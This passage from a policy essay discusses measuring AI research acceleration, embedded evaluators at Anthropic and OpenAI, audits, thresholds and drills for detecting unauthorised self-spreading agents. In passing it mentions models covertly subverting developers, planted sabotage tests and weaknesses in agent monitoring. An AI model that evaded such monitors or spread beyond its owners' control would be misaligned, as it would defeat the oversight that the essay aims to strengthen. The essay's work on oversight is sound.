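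On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones. In its safety document for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had said that this model alone had probably not met the threshold. Judging from expected models is a sensible way to get a warning before the event, but the warning is harder to check because outsiders cannot test a model that does not exist yet.

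A doubled pace is far from proof that the loop can sustain itself, so the delay may not have kept anyone from acting in time. But the delay does show that even a company that invited outsiders in can cross a threshold months before the public hears of it.

### What embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. One argument for such access is that evaluators could catch problems earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

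Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, separately from the assessment it was finishing. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Accenture's independence is harder to establish, because Anthropic pays for its work and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

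OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for models that covertly work against their developers.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training.
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
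- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

These subjects matter, but none of the four has been asked to measure the pace of OpenAI's research, even though it could double during the pilot. Their work is more useful for finding unauthorised agents. One of the claims Apollo will check is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and METR's test could show whether OpenAI would notice if they had.

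Evaluators also have less access than employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Anthropic built its automation index partly from Slack messages, so evaluators who cannot read Slack could not reproduce that kind of measure at OpenAI. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

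Conversations with employees can speed up an evaluation because staff can tell evaluators where to look, but what they say can be hard to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which forbid Apollo to publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers still won't know what was left out.

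Staff also need to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believed it was for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed their account. One of them said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from the people best placed to help them.

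Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading developer, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. With 30,000 agents running at once on Anthropic's research platform, each of the six evaluators would have 5,000 to monitor. Instead of trying to repeat the company's automated measurements by hand, they would do better to check them and set up a few measures of pace that run every week without their involvement.

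### What audits, accords and hotlines add

Periodic assessments can cover several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May, 64 days after the period ended. That delay is reasonable for a careful study of four companies, but a population of 1,000 agents that doubled every week would have grown to more than 500,000 in that time. An annual audit would be slower, since it would begin an average of six months after an event that occurred at a random time of year.

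Audits are better suited to checking that a faster system works. An auditor could confirm that a developer's weekly figures come from the right models and that an alert reaches someone with authority to act. What an auditor can confirm depends on their access. Bodkin and colleagues describe a scale of four assurance levels, proposed by Brundage and colleagues in 2026. From the second level upwards, auditors have deep access for at least several months and can interview staff. The voluntary standard AEF-1, by contrast, covers access to models, data and documents but does not require access to the development process or the people involved.

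Little of this was compulsory in late 2026. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. Illinois's audits are due to start in 2028. California's auditor registry may help people find an auditor, but being listed doesn't give an auditor access to a developer's records. As CSET pointed out, earlier transparency laws did not focus on the automation of AI research. A developer could therefore comply with them without reporting how fast that automation was progressing.

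The European Union has stronger formal powers. Its AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and, since August 2026, fine their developers. These powers would be most useful if they clearly covered models that developers keep internal, but whether they do remains uncertain.

Agents can also spread across borders faster than officials normally exchange information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could shorten the time needed to decide and act if agents running in one country were spreading into the other, though it can't detect the spread. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on what each will report, who will answer, and how a hosting provider can check that a request to suspend accounts is genuine.

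Nobody outside the developers has a role like an embedded evaluator's. Reid and colleagues find that for some of the risks they examine, no existing party is in a position to act. Hosts, model providers and payment firms could shorten the delay by naming an emergency contact, keeping compatible records and agreeing in advance on what evidence justifies a joint suspension.

### Turning a measurement into a limit

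Measurements are useful as warnings only if someone has agreed to act on them. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on research automation, but neither has proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits. Anthropic's twofold threshold applies only to pace, so the share of work that Claude leads could rise from 26 to 60 per cent without crossing any published threshold.

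Recent proposals try to fill this gap. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Amodei has suggested capability checkpoints, while Lifland and colleagues (2026) have proposed capping the compute used for capabilities research and requiring developers to wait before using a new model for AI research. In his second essay, Amodei adds that legislation should include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

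A checkpoint, in its general form, is a level of capability chosen in advance. When a model reaches it, people examine the model and decide how to proceed with development based on what they find. This makes checkpoints flexible, but they depend on timely tests. If progress is twice as fast as expected, a developer that tests every three months will have gone twice as far past the checkpoint by the next test.

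A compute cap applies all the time, so it does not need a warning to trigger it. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips may use no more than 50,000 for capabilities research. Inspectors would need records of how much compute goes to capabilities research rather than other work, and they could not reliably detect breaches smaller than the measurement error in those records. The cap would also become less restrictive as software improved. If software became twice as efficient, the same 50,000 chips would do twice as much research, so a fixed cap would slow self-improvement without necessarily stopping it.

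A mandatory delay slows the feedback loop. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month development cycle, a gain in capability could grow eightfold in 18 months. A three-month delay would lengthen the cycle to nine months, and the gain could grow only fourfold in the same time. The loop would still be above its tipping point. But three months is longer than the ten weeks it takes to detect a doubled pace with weekly measurements, so the developer could see how the last model had affected its research before using the next one.

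These measures could work together, with cheap responses at low thresholds and expensive ones higher up. The levels below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Who acts | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pace above 1.5 times the baseline, with growth in compute ruled out as the cause | Developer, with evaluators | Tell the government within a week, preserve records, tighten security around the weights |
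| Pace above 2 times the baseline, confirmed by evaluators | Developer, then government | Keep the newest model out of research until evaluators report |
| Linked agents with no known owner at three providers | Providers | Save logs, share identifying details, suspend accounts together |
| New copies appear after a joint suspension | Providers and governments | Use emergency powers and international contacts |

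Settling the numbers early matters more than exactly what they are, because a company that has to decide what "too fast" means while it is accelerating will spend part of its response time arguing.

### Cost, secrecy, false alarms and rivals

A developer that holds back its newest model loses research time, and perhaps customers, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Monitoring costs money, and whoever pays for it may gain influence over it. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. A levy on developers, with a public body choosing the evaluators, would weaken the link between funding and influence, but it would require legislation and take time.

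Companies also reasonably fear revealing secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended this by saying that describing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, because a public warning that taught rivals how to accelerate would worsen the danger, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from a government that can keep it confidential.

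The harder dispute is over who decides what to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reports that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. The companies had also discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, which would protect trade secrets but make it harder to notice developers speeding one another up.

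False alarms would be common if thresholds relied on a single estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If the confidence interval around the estimate of 1.9 is treated roughly as a range of probabilities, there was about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure exceeded two and more than a 95 per cent chance that it exceeded 1.5. The evidence would therefore justify the first row of the table but leave the second in dispute.

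Frequent measurement increases the risk of false alarms. Suppose nothing has changed, and a developer raises the alarm whenever a weekly reading is more than two standard errors above normal. If the readings were independent, the developer would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With a limit of three standard errors, the chance falls to about 7 per cent, but real changes take longer to detect. A good compromise is to investigate when a reading passes the lower limit, and to take expensive or disruptive action only when one passes the higher limit.

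The most serious obstacle to a slowdown is rivals who do not join. If a developer with a six-month lead halves its speed and a competitor does not, the lead is gone in a year. The world would then depend on a developer that may have weaker monitoring. Amodei proposes having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.

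This objection applies most strongly to long halts by one company, and much less to measurement, secure records and emergency contacts, which barely slow anyone down. A delay that applied to every leading developer in a country would also leave their ranking relative to one another unchanged, although foreign competitors could still gain on them.

### Testing the alarm before it is needed

An organisation can measure its detection delay by staging a harmless event and timing the response. The organisers record when the event begins and tell only the people needed to prevent an overreaction. They note when the first alert arrives, when someone understands it, when someone with authority decides what to do, and when that action is complete. Timing only the first alert would have made OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack look much better than it was.

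A drill for fast self-improvement can use invented records. The organisers give analysts weekly test scores and figures on computing power. Some sets of records contain a faster trend, some contain a faster trend that new chips fully explain, and some contain no change. The results show how long analysts take to find a real change and how often they raise a false alarm. The organisers should also send one positive result to the board or the government, to find out whether the people there know what they have agreed to do.

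An exercise on proliferation could involve several providers, with their customers' consent. The organisers would place ordinary, fixed test programs on accounts at each company, with shared identifying details and automatic stop times. The programs would not copy themselves or contact anyone outside the exercise. Each provider would see only its own part at first. The exercise would measure how long the providers take to link the accounts and suspend them together, and whether they accidentally suspend real customers.

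The same programme should include Chan and colleagues' tests of oversight, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether anyone catches it. Bodkin and colleagues object that, as described, these tests focus on automated monitoring rather than on whether the people involved understand the work. A company can cover both by having staff explain each alert without AI assistance.

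Outsiders should run some of the drills, because a team that tests its own system tends to share the assumptions behind it. Early in 2026, one member of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI has also done a monitoring exercise with METR and provisionally agreed to another. Details of such weaknesses should go to the people who can fix them, and the public version of the findings can state how many there were, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

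A perfect score on a small test is only weak evidence that a monitoring system works. If the system catches all of 20 planted cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It would have to catch all of 60 planted cases to lower that upper limit to 5 per cent. The result also applies only to cases like the planted ones, so organisers need to vary them and repeat the test whenever the models or the monitoring change.

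The drill timings can then be used in the original test. Suppose that in a proliferation drill the first alert comes 4 days after the population becomes large enough to notice, staff take 11 days to understand it, the providers need 9 days to agree on a response, and removal takes 6. The total is 30 days, which is quick enough if the population doubles weekly but far too slow if it doubles daily. A faster sensor could save at most 4 of those days. Sharing records automatically and agreeing beforehand on when to suspend accounts could save most of the 20 days taken to understand the alert and agree on a response.
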